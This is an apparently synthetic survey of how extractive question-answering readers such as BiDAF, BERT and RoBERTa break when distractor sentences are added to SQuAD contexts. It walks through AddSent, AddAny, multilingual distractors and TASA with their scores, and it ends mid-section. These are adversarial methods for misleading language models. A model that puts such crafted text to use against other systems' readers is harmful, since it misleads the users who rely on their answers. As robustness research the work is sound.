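# Robustness of extractive question-answering models to distractor and rearranged context sentences

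## Span-extraction readers and how an altered context is scored

In extractive question answering, a model called the reader answers a question by copying a span, a continuous stretch of words, from a text supplied with the question. This text is called the context and is usually one paragraph. The positions of the span's first and last words fully determine it.

By 2017 the best reader scored within seven points of humans on the standard test of extractive question answering. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that such readers understood what they read, so they added a misleading sentence to the context and left the question unchanged. Other researchers have moved, split, merged or removed existing sentences. If a careful person would still give the original answer after the change, a reader that understands the text should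 too. Most of the measurements date from 2017 to 2024 and are a historical record of the readers of those years.

### Questions, answers and scores

In one example, a paragraph about the weather opens by defining precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour that "falls under gravity". Later sentences list rain, snow and hail and describe droplets colliding inside a cloud. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the opening sentence and recognise that "under" marks a cause, not a place.

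*SQuAD* (2016), by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span. They were instructed to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the text. Version 1.1 has 87,599 training questions and 10,570 development questions. The test questions stayed hidden, so researchers who alter contexts usually work on the development set.

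Most of these questions can be answered from one sentence, the key sentence, which contains the correct answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 examples by hand and found that only 13.6% involved a back-reference such as a pronoun or needed several sentences. Finding the key sentence was also easier than extracting the exact answer. A plain logistic regression on hand-built features picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but gave exactly the right answer only about 40% of the time.

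Two scores measure the answers. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the reference is "John Elway", and a reader returns "John Elway who led the Broncos". Exact match gives this 0. For F1, dropping "the" leaves five predicted words, of which two are in the reference. Precision, the share of predicted words that are correct, is 2/5. Recall, the share of reference words that the prediction contains, is 2/2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

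$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.4\times 1}{0.4+1}\approx 0.57$$

Development and test questions have several reference answers, because different people mark slightly different spans. The scorer takes the best F1 over the references for each question, then averages over all questions. Papers usually report the result on a scale of 0 to 100.

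Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, preferred F1 because the edges of an answer are often arbitrary. A reader that returns "Charles III" where the reference has "King Charles III" deserves some credit, and F1 gives it 0.8. But both scores compare words and ignore positions, so a reader that copies the right name out of the wrong sentence gets full marks. Ignoring positions also makes a rearranged context easy to score. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of a paragraph, they kept the answer text and only updated its recorded starting position.

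Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer somewhere in the paragraph, so a reader can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) identified this weakness in *Know What You Don't Know* and built SQuAD 2.0 to address it. They kept the old questions and added 53,775 unanswerable ones, each written so that the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

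On an unanswerable question, the reader should abstain, which scores 1 under both exact match and F1, while any answer scores 0. The best reader tested reached 85.8 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, but the same design, trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, reached only 66.3, compared with 89.5 for humans. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted decoys. The same was true for humans, so this shows that the decoys were good but is little evidence about readers in particular. The option to abstain matters when an alteration removes the key sentence, because a reader trained only on SQuAD 1.1 cannot abstain.

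### The readers

These experiments use three families of readers, which differ mainly in how they turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers).

The oldest span-extraction readers are recurrent networks with attention. A recurrent network reads a text token by token and keeps a running state, and attention lets it weigh each context token against the tokens of the question. Match-LSTM (Wang and Jiang, 2016, *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*) matches the context to the question at every step. BiDAF (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016, *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*) computes attention from context to question and from question to context. As single models, Match-LSTM scored 73.7 F1 and BiDAF scored 77.3 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set.

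The next readers used ELMo embeddings. Older word vectors represented a word the same way in every sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, computed vectors that depend on the whole sentence, using a bidirectional recurrent language model pretrained on about 30 million sentences. Adding these vectors to an improved BiDAF raised its test F1 from 81.1 to 85.8.

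Transformer encoders drop the running state and compute each token's vector directly from every other token, to its left and its right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained a transformer encoder to fill in masked words and then fine-tuned it on SQuAD. Their larger, 340-million-parameter version reached 90.9 F1 on the development set. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the pretraining with better settings and concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Their model keeps BERT's architecture but was trained on 160GB of text, more than ten times as much, according to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). *ELECTRA* (2020) changed the pretraining task so that a small network replaces words and the main network learns to spot the replacements. Only the main network is then fine-tuned, as *Structural Self-Supervised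 Objectives for Transformers* (2023) explains.

### How a reader picks a span

The last step hardly differs between the families. In BERT, fine-tuning adds two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. Write $T_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$. The dot product $S\cdot T_i$ is that token's start score and $E\cdot T_i$ is its end score. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns start scores into probabilities:

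$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S\cdot T_k}}$$

End scores go through the same formula. Training raises the probability of the correct start and the correct end. To answer a question, the reader adds up the two scores for each candidate span and returns the span with the highest sum:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j,\qquad j\ge i$$

BiDAF picks the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities. This is equivalent to picking the span with the largest sum of start and end scores, because the logarithm of the product is that sum minus a quantity that is the same for every span.

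Jia and Liang appended a sentence to the Super Bowl paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of BiDAF that combines several trained copies had answered "John Elway" before the change and answered "Jeff Dean" after it. The added sentence does not answer the question and contradicts nothing in the paragraph, but it mentions a quarterback, a number and a Bowl with a Roman numeral.

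In the formula, the extra sentence adds candidate spans that compete with the correct answer. A context of 120 words, about the SQuAD average, has 7,260 possible spans. Appending an 11-word sentence adds 1,386 more. Of these, 66 lie wholly inside the new sentence, and the other 1,320 start in the old text and end in the new.

Suppose the correct span scores 9.0 and its nearest rival in the original paragraph scores 6.0. A softmax over those two gives the correct span 0.95. Then the distractor sentence arrives with a span that scores 9.5. Between the correct span and the distractor span, the softmax gives

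$$\frac{e^{9.0}}{e^{9.0}+e^{9.5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}}\approx 0.38$$

to the correct span and 0.62 to the distractor span. The correct span still scores 9.0, exactly as before, and it loses anyway.

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 2.0 and 2.5 would give the same 0.38 and 0.62. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) pointed out that adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so training never fixes what a high score means in absolute terms. They also suspected that a reader trained only on paragraphs containing answers may come to rely on patterns that work only when an answer is present, above all a match between the type of the span and the type the question asks for. For the question "Who was Warsz?", their reader gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" in one paragraph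 than to the correct "nobleman" in another. Clark and Gardner compared these errors to the ones that distractor sentences cause.

The worked example leaves out the new sentence's effect on the scores of the old spans. A token's vector depends on the rest of the context, so those scores also shift, and in principle a reader could switch to a wrong span within the original paragraph. In practice, the wrong answers are mostly in the new sentence. Jia and Liang examined questions that four readers (Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single model and as an ensemble) had answered correctly before the addition and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the predicted span was in the added sentence. Straddling spans also occur. The single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, which can happen when the end position moves to the new sentence and the start position stays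 in the original paragraph. Match-LSTM has a built-in limit on answer length that prevents this.

The option to abstain gives limited protection against distractors. BERT's version for SQuAD 2.0 computes a no-answer score and gives an answer only if the best span beats that score by a set margin. The test applies to the highest-scoring span, even if that span is a distractor. For example, if the no-answer score plus the margin is 9.2, the reader abstains when the correct span leads with 9.0, but answers "Jeff Dean" when the distractor span scores 9.5.

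### Adversarial accuracy and valid alterations

To put a number on all this, Jia and Liang start from ordinary accuracy. Let $f$ be the reader, $(p,q,a)$ a paragraph, question and answer from a test set $D$, and $v$ the F1 of the reader's prediction on that example. Standard accuracy is the average of $v$ over $D$. An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the reader too, and returns an altered example $(p',q',a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the alteration:

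$$\text{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

For an added sentence $s$, the altered example is $(p+s,q,a)$, with the question and the answer untouched.

The formula alone would allow any alteration, so they impose two conditions. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a human would judge $a'$ the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. It must also be "close" to the original in some sense, which they do not quantify. An extra sentence at the end of a paragraph clearly qualifies. They avoided adding one in the middle because it can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

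To check validity, Jia and Liang read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found one that could pass as an answer to the question. They also gave the altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, whose F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved candidates, and to 79.5 under AddSent, an adversary that tries up to five versions against the reader and keeps the one that lowers its score the most.

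Most of that second drop probably has little to do with the sentences. If five groups of people answer the same question, there is a fair chance that one of them will make a mistake, and a procedure that keeps the worst result will count it. Whether $A$ uses the optional $f$ therefore matters when comparing scores. An adversary that queries the reader measures a worst case on a test specific to that reader, while one that doesn't gives every reader the same, milder test.

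### Overstability and oversensitivity

A reader can fail on an altered context in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the meaning has not changed. Image classifiers are known for this weakness, since noise too faint for a person to notice can change the label. Overstability means failing to detect that the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which report different events that an overstable reader does not distinguish.

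Distractor sentences test for overstability, because a reader that falls for one has failed to distinguish the added sentence from the one that answers the question, even though the two differ in meaning. The error can look like oversensitivity because the reader changes an answer it should have kept.

Reordering the sentences of a context, or splitting a long sentence in two, tests for oversensitivity. The facts stay the same, so the answer should too. But not every reordering is a valid test. For example, one SQuAD question asks what collection the Theatre & Performance galleries of the V&A museum hold. The paragraph first says when the galleries opened, and a later sentence begins "They hold the UK's biggest national collection". If the sentences are shuffled, "They" may follow a sentence about something else. A model that then changes its answer has lost information that a person would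 also have needed.

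## Distractor sentences written from the question

Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, builds a distractor sentence from the question. It changes enough words that the question is about something else, then writes a sentence that gives a made-up answer to the changed question. Adding a sentence about something else leaves the paragraph's original facts unchanged. Jia and Liang also considered rewording the paragraph, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and a program can't easily guarantee that the answer stays the same.

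### From a question to a distractor

Their running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

In step 1, AddSent alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word relations, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words used in similar ways lie close together, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If no word changes, AddSent returns the original paragraph, because a fake answer to the unaltered question would contradict the real one.

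Step 2 picks the fake answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types, mostly from a language-analysis program's labels for names and parts of speech, and chose a fake answer for each type by hand. The fake answer is "Jeff Dean" for a person and "Central Park" for a proper noun that the program did not classify as a particular kind of name, such as the correct answer to the ABC question.

Step 3 turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules based on the question's grammatical structure. One rule turns "what [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". In this example, it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

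The rules often produce clumsy English, so in step 4 five crowdworkers independently edit the sentence, giving up to five versions. Three more crowdworkers then discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. If no versions remain, the paragraph stays unchanged.

The finished sentence keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution", four of the question's six content words, in their original order. A model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question is likely to choose this one. To reject it, the model has to distinguish NBC from ABC and foreign distribution from domestic.

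AddSent uses the model's answers, but not its internals, to pick the most damaging of the surviving versions. A variant called AddOneSent adds one surviving version at random and needs no access to the model or to any training data.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the SQuAD development set. They designed the procedure using only the four Match-LSTM and BiDAF models, and used the other twelve to check that it worked on models it was not designed around. Mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 46.6 under AddOneSent, which adds a randomly chosen sentence, and to 36.4 under AddSent, which uses the worst sentence for each model.

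| Reader, 2017 | Original F1 | AddOneSent F1 | AddSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Mean of all 16 readers | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

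Accuracy on the original paragraphs did not reliably predict robustness. The Dynamic Chunk Reader scored almost 11 points below the BiDAF ensemble on those paragraphs but scored higher under AddSent. Combining several copies of BiDAF raised its ordinary score by 4.5 points but did not improve its AddSent score. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored about 6 points higher than the other models under AddSent. Jia and Liang suspected that the model's self-alignment layer was responsible, but they didn't test this by removing it. The layer relates distant parts of the paragraph, which may help the model gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

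If anything, these averages understate the effect of the distractors, because they include questions for which AddSent found nothing to change or the crowdworkers approved no version of the distractor. On those questions, the model repeats its original answer.

Distractors that lowered one model's score the most also tended to lower the scores of others. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 on distractors chosen against itself, 40.3 on those chosen against the single Match-LSTM model, and 45.7 on random ones. Match-LSTM scored 27.3 on distractors chosen against itself, 32.7 on those chosen against BiDAF, and 39.0 on random ones. Roughly half of the extra difficulty from choosing the worst sentence therefore carried over between two models with different designs, which suggests that they shared a weakness. The transfer was much weaker for AddAny, a second procedure that searches for a string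 of words that harms one particular model.

### What people did with the same paragraphs

A short calculation shows how much AddSent's worst-of-five selection alone could lower the human score. Jia and Liang showed each paragraph to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Suppose such a group gets 4% of questions wrong through carelessness, whatever the paragraph contains. If five groups each see one version of the same paragraph, the chance that at least one group slips is

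$$1-0.96^5\approx 0.18$$

and AddSent records that slip as the result. A trained reader doesn't slip in this way, because it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same text. AddOneSent takes a single try from everyone, which makes it the fairer comparison. On that test people lost 3.4 points and the 16 readers lost 28.8 on average.

The location of the wrong answers supports this account. When a model's answer changed from correct to wrong, the new answer nearly always came from the distractor. For the crowdworkers, this happened in only 27.3% of cases, so the distractor sometimes misled them, but most of their errors were unrelated to it.

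Jia and Liang checked 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble by hand and found one doubtful case, where AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with the near-synonym "Islamic". Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but none was hard to understand.

### Which distractors succeed

In 75 of those 100 failures, the reader missed that the distractor had a different name from the question. In 33 it missed an antonym of a question word, and in 17 it missed a different number or date. Some distractors had more than one of these changes. A few failures were cruder. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the reader answered "corruption".

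Distractors were more likely to cause errors on long questions than on short ones. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, but only 11.8% of those in which the distractor made it answer incorrectly. This is because AddSent may change only a word or two in step 1, which leaves many words for the distractor to share with a long question but can leave almost none with a short one. For "Who was Count of Melfi", AddSent produced "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", which has no content word in common with the question.

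Models were also more robust to distractors when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. In 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of its failures. This is probably because AddSent's substitutions break up such sequences in the distractor, so the original sentence is still the closer match. If so, the successes are little better evidence of comprehension than the failures, since in both cases the model chose the sentence worded most like the question.

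Overlap with the question matters, but a model need not weigh all the shared words equally. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured how much each question word contributed to a model's answer. They studied a 2018 model by Yu and colleagues that combines self-attention with convolution, which processes small windows of neighbouring words. The model scored 84.6 F1 on SQuAD.

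Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the real question with an empty one while the paragraph stays the same. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents the question, $x'$ the corresponding list for the empty question, and $F(x)$ the probability that the reader gives to its answer. The method moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and adds up how strongly the probability responds to each input along the way:

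$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions, called attributions, add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. If the answer has probability 0.05 with an empty question and 0.90 with the full one, the attributions of the question's words add up to 0.85. A word that doesn't affect the output has an attribution of zero.

In a sample of 100 AddSent examples, Mudrakarta and colleagues found two situations in which a distractor worked. In the first, the distractor changed a question word that had little influence on the model's answer. For example, "Super" had a low attribution in "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the answer. In the second, the paragraph lacked an important word from the question. One question asked at which hotel the Panthers stayed, the paragraph never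 used the word "hotel", and adding "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" changed the answer.

They then looked at 1,000 question-distractor pairs for which the reader had originally answered correctly. The distractor succeeded in 508 of them. It failed 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise.

This is a real difference, but it leaves a lot unexplained, since 37% of the distractors without a high-attribution word still fooled the model. The correlation may also partly reflect overall word overlap with the question, because a distractor that lacks one important word probably lacks others too.

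Mudrakarta and colleagues came closer to a causal test by taking distractors that had failed and putting the important word back. "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had not fooled the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand failed on a question about Victoria's rank in Australia, but a version that kept "Australia" worked. All five of the repairs they give succeeded, but in three they also moved the sentence to the front of the paragraph, which may have contributed to their success.

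### Transformer encoders on the same test

Transformer encoders did much better on these tests than the readers of 2017, without any training on distractors. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a transformer pretrained to predict words in varying orders. They reported exact match, which is stricter than F1. RoBERTa fell from 85.8 to 70.3 under AddOneSent and to 61.5 under AddSent. BERT fell from 82.5 to 64.6 and 55.9. A Match-LSTM reader that they ran for comparison fell from 60.8 to 30.0 and 24.8. Under AddSent, the three transformers lost 28% to 32% of their original scores, compared with 59% for Match-LSTM.

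*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports F1 scores for BERT-base, the smaller BERT, and *InfoBERT* (2020) reports them for RoBERTa-large. These scores can be compared with the 2017 figures. Both models were trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions.

| | Original F1 | AddOneSent F1 | AddSent F1 | Loss under AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 16 readers, 2017 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
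| BERT-base, 2020 | 88.5 | 64.8 | 54.0 | 23.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, 2020 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 72.9 | 12.9 |
| People, 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 3.4 |

RoBERTa-large was about level with people on ordinary paragraphs but almost 9 points behind them when one random distractor was added. *InfoBERT* narrowed this gap with an extra training objective that discourages reliance on fragile words. This raised F1 to 84.6 under AddOneSent and 78.5 under AddSent, without using any distractor sentences in training. Small differences in such tables mean little, since an ordinary BERT-base model scored 51.0 under AddSent in *QAInfomax* (2019), 3 points less than in the table above.

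A larger source of confusion is which model a paper's distractors were chosen against. In Aspillaga and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa's exact match was 61.5 on distractors chosen against RoBERTa itself but 67.8 on those chosen against the single Match-LSTM model from 2017. For BERT, the two figures were 55.9 and 62.8. Reusing an old set of worst-case sentences therefore makes a new model look 6 or 7 points better than a true AddSent test would. The old sentences were only slightly harder for these two models than random ones. RoBERTa scored 66.0 on distractors chosen against BERT, lower than on the Match-LSTM set, so the two transformers shared some weaknesses that Match-LSTM did not have.

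Among these three transformers, the models with higher ordinary scores also scored higher under AddOneSent, which Aspillaga and colleagues took as a hopeful sign that the models were not just memorising. In one of their examples, however, the question was "What company took over Edison Machine works?", the answer was General Electric, and the distractor was "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well." All three models answered "Stark Industries", XLNet with a probability of 43.3%, BERT with 75.5%, and RoBERTa, the strongest of them on ordinary questions, with 99.9%. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can give a high probability to this kind of wrong answer.

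In a university course project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested two sizes of ELECTRA on AddSent. Exact match fell from 78.16 to 53.99 for ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and from 85.46 to 68.90 for ELECTRA-base (110 million), relative losses of 31% and 19%. ELECTRA, a type of model introduced in 2020, was therefore still vulnerable to distractor sentences, though the larger version was less so. They describe AddSent as a ready-made test set and mention no step that picks the worst sentence for ELECTRA, so true worst-case scores could be lower.

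They also report scores of 88 to 90 after training on AddSent examples. However, their training mix contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the number in the SQuAD development set, so they may have trained on questions they also used for testing. If so, the scores are weak evidence of robustness.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh found that only 20.7% of ELECTRA-small's errors were answers from a distractor, compared with 96.6% for the earlier readers in Jia and Liang's 2017 analysis. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jia and Liang counted only questions that a reader had answered correctly before the distractor was added, while Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh counted every error, including the many that a small reader makes on an unaltered paragraph. Nearly a third of the errors they counted were partly correct answers, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos".

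They also link 40.4% of the errors to confusion about negation. This is hard to explain, because AddSent replaces words and has no step that inserts "not" or "never". They may have applied the label to any example that contained a negative word.

### Distractors in several languages

With a multilingual question-answering model, researchers can separate a distractor's topic from its wording, because a distractor in another language can make the same claim while sharing hardly any words with the question. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) tried this in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* with multilingual BERT, a model pretrained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on English SQuAD and tested it on MLQA, which has parallel questions and contexts in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese, so the question can be in one language and the context in another.

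Rosenthal and colleagues made their distractors with a modified AddSent recipe. A program turned the question into a statement, inserted a random name of the right type as the answer, and replaced one name from the question. They put the sentence at a random place in the context without having crowdworkers correct it. They also made versions that keep all the question's names and versions with no answer in them, and they translated everything into the other six languages.

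The first tests used only English. On SQuAD, distractors with a random answer and one changed name lowered the F1 of the English BERT-base reader from 86.0 to 47.8. Multilingual BERT started higher, at 89.0, and fell further, to 38.3. Two other kinds of distractor contained no answer. They lowered multilingual BERT's score to between 62 and 68, while the English reader lost 9 points with one kind and none with the other. So a sentence that resembled the question could make multilingual BERT miss the correct answer even when the sentence contained no plausible alternative.

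Across all pairs of languages, multilingual BERT averaged 52.1 F1 without distractors. With distractors that had a random answer and one changed name, the result depended heavily on the language of the added sentence:

| Language of the distractor | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| No distractor | 52.1 |
| Chinese | 37.8 |
| Same as the context | 36.3 |
| German | 33.1 |
| English | 27.7 |
| Same as the question | 15.7 |

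Distractors in the question's language did by far the most damage. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model tends to choose answers in that language. Shared words may explain much of this. The seven languages give 49 pairings of question and context, and the two languages differ in 42 of them. In those cases the original text shares few words with the question, so a distractor in the question's language is often the only sentence that shares many words with it. A person would easily recognize such a distractor as foreign, for instance a Spanish sentence in a German paragraph.

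English distractors also lowered the model's scores more than German ones, and German ones more than Chinese ones. This fits with the model's question-answering training, which was entirely in English. Rosenthal and colleagues trained another version on translated questions to see whether its preference for English would weaken, but the paper gives two different scores for that version with English distractors, 27.7 in one table and 18.8 in another, so the result is unclear.

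The most damaging distractors kept every name in the question and changed only the answer. On English SQuAD, they lowered multilingual BERT's score to 13.0. This score isn't comparable with AddSent's results because, unlike AddSent's distractors, these contradict the correct answer. For example, one paragraph credits the mural on a university library to the artist Millard Sheets, and the distractor attributes it to "The National Declassification Center artist". People recognised the false sentence in 19 of 20 cases, but a reader with no other source of facts has to choose between two conflicting claims.

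### Are the sentences too strange to count?

One objection to AddSent is that people would not write its distractor sentences in real articles. An article about ABC would not mention the NBC division of Central Park, and a paragraph about John Elway would not end with Jeff Dean's shirt number in the Champ Bowl. The crowdworkers in step 4 checked grammar and compatibility with the answer, not whether the sentence belonged in the paragraph. Training on Wikipedia did little to teach models to handle a near copy of the question about something else, so their failures might reflect unfamiliar input more than poor comprehension.

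AddOneSent's sentences are just as odd, but nobody chose them to fool a particular model, and they still lowered the 2017 models' scores by 29 points. The drop therefore doesn't come only from searching for the worst case. Humans scored 89.2, so the altered paragraphs remain answerable. The position of the sentence can't be the whole problem either, since Rosenthal and colleagues put theirs in random places and also got large drops.

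However, the human scores don't show how people avoided the distractor. They may have compared its facts with the question, as the test was designed to require, or they may have noticed a sentence that didn't belong and skipped it. Rosenthal and colleagues asked two English speakers to find the odd sentence in 100 passages, or say there wasn't one. The two were right 95% of the time before seeing the question and 99% after. This suggests that people could often discard a distractor without knowing the question, so a high human score is weaker evidence of careful matching than it first appears.

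If a distractor sentence is odd enough to spot easily, a model that understands the paragraph well should be able to spot it too, so the oddness makes the failure worse. The oddness is a stronger objection to using the scores to predict how often a model will go wrong on ordinary text. AddSent tailors a sentence to each question, which happens in real texts only by accident, and the encoder models in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) lost at most 3.06% of their F1 when the changes to the paragraph came from real Wikipedia edits.

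## Distractor text found by searching against a model

AddSent uses the question-answering model only to choose among at most five finished sentences. A search method uses the model's responses to build the distractor. It changes a word, measures whether a wrong answer has become more likely, and keeps the change if it has. Some search methods need only the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Others need gradients, which describe how fast and in which direction the model's scores change when the numbers representing an input word change slightly. Computing gradients requires the model's internal parameters.

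### AddAny and AddCommon

Jia and Liang designed AddAny to append any ten words, grammatical or not. The search starts from ten random words out of the 1,000 most common in English and visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 new random common words and every word of the question, then keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1. Expected F1 is the average over all the answers the reader might give, weighted by their probabilities:

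$$\mathbb{E}[F_1]=\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid p+s,\,q)\;F_1(\hat a,a)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and an unrelated answer 0.3, and a new word changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The model still returns the correct answer, so its ordinary F1 remains 1, but its expected F1 falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the search keeps the word. If the search used only the final answer, almost every single-word change would appear to have no effect.

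The search ends when the reader's top answer has an F1 of 0. It makes at most six passes over the ten positions. After three failed passes, it adds four new random sequences and works on all five in parallel. For an 11-word question, one pass over a single sequence takes about 310 queries, so a search that uses all six passes takes about 5,600. AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the candidates.

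| Text added (F1 of each reader, 2017) | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddCommon, found against the same reader | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny, found against Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny, found against Match-LSTM, ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny, found against BiDAF, single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
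| AddAny, found against BiDAF, ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

When four models were each tested on distractor text found by searching against that same model, their mean F1 fell from about 76 to 6.7 under AddAny and to 46.1 under AddCommon. Letting the search use the question's own words therefore lowered F1 by about 39 more points. Common words alone lowered F1 almost as much as a random AddSent sentence, which left the same models at about 43. A distractor can therefore work without the names and rare terms that tie it to one question. It may still share some words with the question, since any list of the 1,000 most common English words includes "what" and "the".

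AddAny's text lost most of its effect on other models. The twelve scores for text found against a different model average 51.0, so only a little over a third of the drop in score carried over. For AddSent, the share is about 90%. AddSent chooses from five sentences, all close to the question, so it can hardly adapt to one model's peculiarities. AddAny has thousands of tries and stops as soon as its one target fails, so it can settle on a combination that works only with that model's parameters. The table supports this explanation. Text found against an ensemble, which has to mislead several trained copies at once, lowered the scores of the other design by 6 to 10 points more than text found against a single model did.

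### TASA

In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) used answer probabilities to produce much more readable text. They call their method black-box, but it needs the model's probability for the correct answer as well as its final answer.

They first tested how much BERT-base depends on keywords, meaning the content words, other than names, that the key sentence shares with the question. Deleting the keywords from the key sentence lowered exact match by 18.6 points, while deleting the shared names lowered it by 5.4. Keeping only the keywords and the answer lowered it by 5.3 points, while the best-scoring shuffles of those words raised it by 4.1. This increase is less surprising given that the shuffles were chosen by their scores and that a key sentence cut down to "was located San Francisco" contains little except the answer.

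TASA, short for Twin Answer Sentences Attack, makes two edits based on this finding:

1. It replaces pronouns in the context with the names they refer to, then replaces keywords in the key sentence with synonyms. It starts with the keywords whose masking most lowers the probability of the correct answer, and keeps the five most damaging versions after each replacement. A separate model discards versions that make the question unanswerable, and a second filter removes those that read badly or stray too far from the original.
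2. It copies the original key sentence, leaves the keywords alone, and swaps the other names and nouns for random ones of the same type. It also replaces the answer with a false one and appends the result to the context.

One SQuAD question asks what Tesla's father originally wanted him to do. The paragraph states that "his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood". TASA changed this to "his dad had in the beginning required him to enter the priesthood". It then added a sentence about the father of "The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs", who "had originally wanted him to sadden the businessman". BERT answered "sadden the businessman".

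Cao and colleagues attacked BERT-base, BiDAF and SpanBERT-large, a BERT variant pretrained to fill in whole spans of text. They used SQuAD, NewsQA (news articles), Natural Questions (search-engine queries), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TriviaQA (quiz questions).

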